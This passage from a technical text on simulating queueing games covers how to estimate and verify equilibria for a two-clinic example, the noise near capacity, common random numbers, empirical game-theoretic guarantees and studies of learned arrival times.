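Repeating a simulation with new seeds shows how much of the result is noise, and repeating it from new starting points may lead to other equilibria. The two-clinic game has only one equilibrium, so different starting points only check the program. Each new run needs its own warm-up, which is a reason to prefer one long run over many short ones. *The Efficiency of One Long Run Versus Independent Replications in Steady-State Simulation* broadly supports a single long run but finds that several runs are sometimes more efficient. A few long runs with different seeds are a reasonable compromise, because the differences between them give a direct estimate of the error.

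With grid points at λ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the slow clinic first has patients at λ = 3, so the breakpoint is at least 2 but below 3. The quickest way to locate it is to send everyone to the fast clinic and find the arrival rate at which the mean time there reaches 30 minutes, the time for treatment at an empty slow clinic. Near λ = 2, the mean time rises by 15 minutes for each extra patient per hour. A simulation of 10,000 patients estimates the mean time with a standard error of 0.8 minutes, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 patients per hour for the breakpoint. A grid with much smaller spacing than that would be pointless without longer runs.

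### An equilibrium checked by a second simulation

Ravner and Snitkovsky (2021) ran such a test in *Stochastic Approximation of Symmetric Nash Equilibria in Queueing Games*, using a game whose equilibrium has no known formula. Customers arrive in bursts and either choose one of two servers or stay away. Both servers take an average of one unit of time per customer. The first takes between 0.5 and 1.5 units, while the second takes no time for 90% of customers and 10 units for the rest. Customers gain 5 from service and lose 1 per unit of time.

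As in the jockeying simulations, the researchers' program adjusts the strategy during one long run, but only when both queues are empty. After a million adjustments, 52.5 per cent of customers chose the steady server, 33.0 per cent chose the erratic one and 14.5 per cent stayed away.

Ravner and Snitkovsky then fixed these shares and simulated two million new arrivals at each queue. The mean waits before service were 4.006 and 4.005. Adding one unit for service brings the total cost very close to 5, so customers are nearly indifferent between all three options. Allowing for sampling error, they concluded with more than 99 per cent certainty that no customer could gain more than 0.028 by switching.

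This test is convincing because the second simulation used new random numbers. A search tends to settle where the waits happened to look equal, so testing the result on the same data would understate the regret.

### Why estimates are noisier near capacity

One long treatment delays everyone behind it, so successive waits are similar, and 10,000 of them contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones. The problem gets worse near capacity, where queues take longer to clear. *Monte Carlo Estimation of the Mean Queue Size* shows that as the load ρ approaches 1, the run length must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)² to keep the same percentage error in the mean queue length.

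When λ rises from 4 to 5, the load at the fast clinic rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The simulation must then include nearly five times as many patients to keep the same percentage error in the mean time, and about 19 times as many to keep the same error in minutes.

The error in the estimated share hardly changes as the arrival rate rises, however, because the waits also respond more sharply to the split. With 10,000 patients in total, the share's standard error is about 0.013 at λ = 3, 0.012 at λ = 4 and 0.011 at λ = 5. But an error of this size makes the clinics' mean times differ by two minutes at λ = 3, six at λ = 4 and 26 at λ = 5. A study that reports shares to two decimal places may therefore look equally accurate at every load, even though its high-load results are much further from equilibrium.

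In *How hard are steady-state queueing simulations?*, however, Ni and Henderson (2015) found that modest simulation runs are enough for some heavily used queues, including ones where customers leave if the wait is too long. These early departures keep the queue short, so it recovers quickly from congestion.

### Common random numbers

Suppose the program compares shares of 0.75 and 0.76 at the fast clinic when λ = 4. The true difference between the clinics' mean times rises by about five minutes. With 10,000 new patients for each share, the standard error of that change is about eight minutes, so the simulated difference would move in the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time, and the curves might appear to cross several times.

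Using the same random numbers for both shares removes this problem. The simulation gives each patient an arrival time, an amount of work for the doctor and a random number between 0 and 1, and sends the patient to the fast clinic if the number is below the chosen share. Raising the share from 0.75 to 0.76 then moves only about one patient in 100 and leaves all other inputs the same.

At each arrival, the program should record how long the patient would spend at each clinic, whichever one the patient chooses. Ravner and Snitkovsky record the value of every option in this way. Moving patients to the fast clinic can only lengthen the wait there and shorten it at the slow one. The simulated time at the fast clinic minus the time at the slow one therefore never falls as more patients choose the fast clinic, and it changes sign only once.

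Even with common random numbers, the estimated crossing point can be wrong. If the simulated patients happen to need unusually long treatments, the error affects every point on the curve. The study still needs several seeds, with each seed used at every share and, where possible, at every grid point.

Researchers can also reduce noise by correcting for luck that they can measure. If treatments in a run took 2 per cent longer than their known average, the program can estimate how much this lengthened the waits and subtract it. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) report in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that, in a trading game where one simulation took seven hours of computing, correcting for consumer demand cut the simulation needed by up to half.

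### What an estimated game guarantees

Wellman and colleagues survey a method developed for auctions, markets and other games that are too complex to solve with formulas. Researchers choose a limited set of strategies, simulate combinations of them, and solve the resulting table of average payoffs as if it were the original game.

The main guarantee requires every payoff in the table to be within ε of its true value. The gain from switching is the difference between two payoffs, so its error is at most 2ε. A true equilibrium therefore has a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game, and a researcher who collects every arrangement with an estimated regret of up to 2ε finds all the true equilibria. The collection may also include arrangements that are not equilibria, but no player in them could gain more than 4ε by switching.

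Suppose the simulated mean time at each of the two clinics is within three minutes of the true mean. If the simulated times are equal at some split, the true times at that split differ by at most six minutes. At λ = 4, the share at the fast clinic is then between about 0.74 and 0.76. At λ = 5, the range is only 0.6975 to 0.7025, but getting within three minutes takes a much longer simulation run.

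The number of samples needed follows from a standard inequality. If payoffs vary over a range c and the table has K of them, then

c² × ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²)

independent samples of each combination are enough for all K to be within ε with probability 1 − δ. For a range of 60 minutes, 100 payoffs, an error of three minutes and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 1,660 samples. Waits in a queue are neither independent nor limited to a fixed range, so the formula does not apply to individual patients. Nor can the guarantee cover splits that overload a clinic, where the true mean time is infinite. The researcher has to exclude those splits first.

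The bound is also very cautious. In Wellman and colleagues' example of a small auction with 20 samples per combination, it guaranteed only that the estimated payoffs were within about 5.6 of the true ones. They then estimated the regret by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the existing data and recalculating the result, and found that it was below 0.72 with 95 per cent confidence. The true value was 0.01. In a queueing study, the bootstrap should resample whole runs instead of single waits, because successive waits are correlated.

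With few samples, false equilibria can be common. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and tested 27 combinations of strategies in each, using a tolerance based on the number of samples. With 100 samples per combination, many combinations that were not equilibria passed the test, but most of these stopped passing as the number rose to 1,000. The share of games in which a combination passes therefore depends on the length of the simulations and the tolerance as well as on the games.

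The guarantee covers only the strategies in the table, and adding more does not always help. Wellman and colleagues give a game with four strategies in which, as the strategies are added in order, the true regret of the equilibrium found rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then falls to 0 when the last is included. The estimated shares can also be inaccurate even when regret is low, as they were for the waiting limits in the jockeying model at light load.

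### Simulated customers who choose when to arrive

In *A discrete-time single-server Poisson queueing game*, Sakuma, Masuyama and Fukuda (2019) compared a simulated population directly with a computed equilibrium. Each customer chooses one of 21 time slots to arrive at a single server and wants to wait as little as possible. The number of customers each day is Poisson distributed with a mean of five. Nobody can arrive before opening, and the server takes people who arrive in the same slot in random order.

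To compute the equilibrium, Sakuma and colleagues guess the share of customers who arrive in the first slot. A customer in that slot waits, on average, for half of the others in it, so the guess determines the mean wait. The share in each later slot must give the same mean wait, or be zero if the wait would be longer even if nobody arrived in that slot. They adjust the guess until the shares add up to 1.

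In equilibrium, many customers arrive at opening, none arrive in the next few slots, and arrivals then resume until closing. The mean waits they report imply these shares for the opening slot:

| Mean service time (slots) | Fixed service times | Moderately variable | Highly variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 40% | 57% |
| 4 | 46% | 57% | 75% |
| 5 | 62% | 73% | 90% |

The rush to arrive early grows with the load and with the variability of service times. Arriving later is riskier when one earlier customer may occupy the server for a long time.

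The simulation had 100 customers, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming on a given day. At first they chose slots at random. As they gained experience, they increasingly chose the slot where their own average wait had been shortest. After 20,000 days, or about 1,000 visits each, their arrival times closely resembled the computed equilibrium for all three mean service times and all three kinds of service. Sakuma and colleagues compared the simulated and computed results by plotting them and did not measure the remaining regret.

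They also varied how quickly customers begin to rely on their experience. Quick learners were already moving towards the opening slot after 200 days. According to the paper's formula, the slowest learners still chose at random about a fifth of the time after 100 visits, which take 2,000 days on average. All the populations eventually reached similar arrival times, so learning speed mattered only for studies that stop early.

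The population's choices match the mixed strategy, but an individual customer's choices do not. An experienced customer in the simulation nearly always goes to the slot with the best personal record, and the mixture arises because customers have different favourites. Those favourites partly reflect luck, because one bad wait early on can put a customer off a slot for good. A slot that seemed good by chance, however, gets more visits, which correct the mistake.

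Sakuma and colleagues could not prove that the equilibrium is unique, although their calculations suggest it is. The simulations add little evidence, because every population began by choosing slots at random. The runs would have missed any equilibrium that customers could reach only from a different start.
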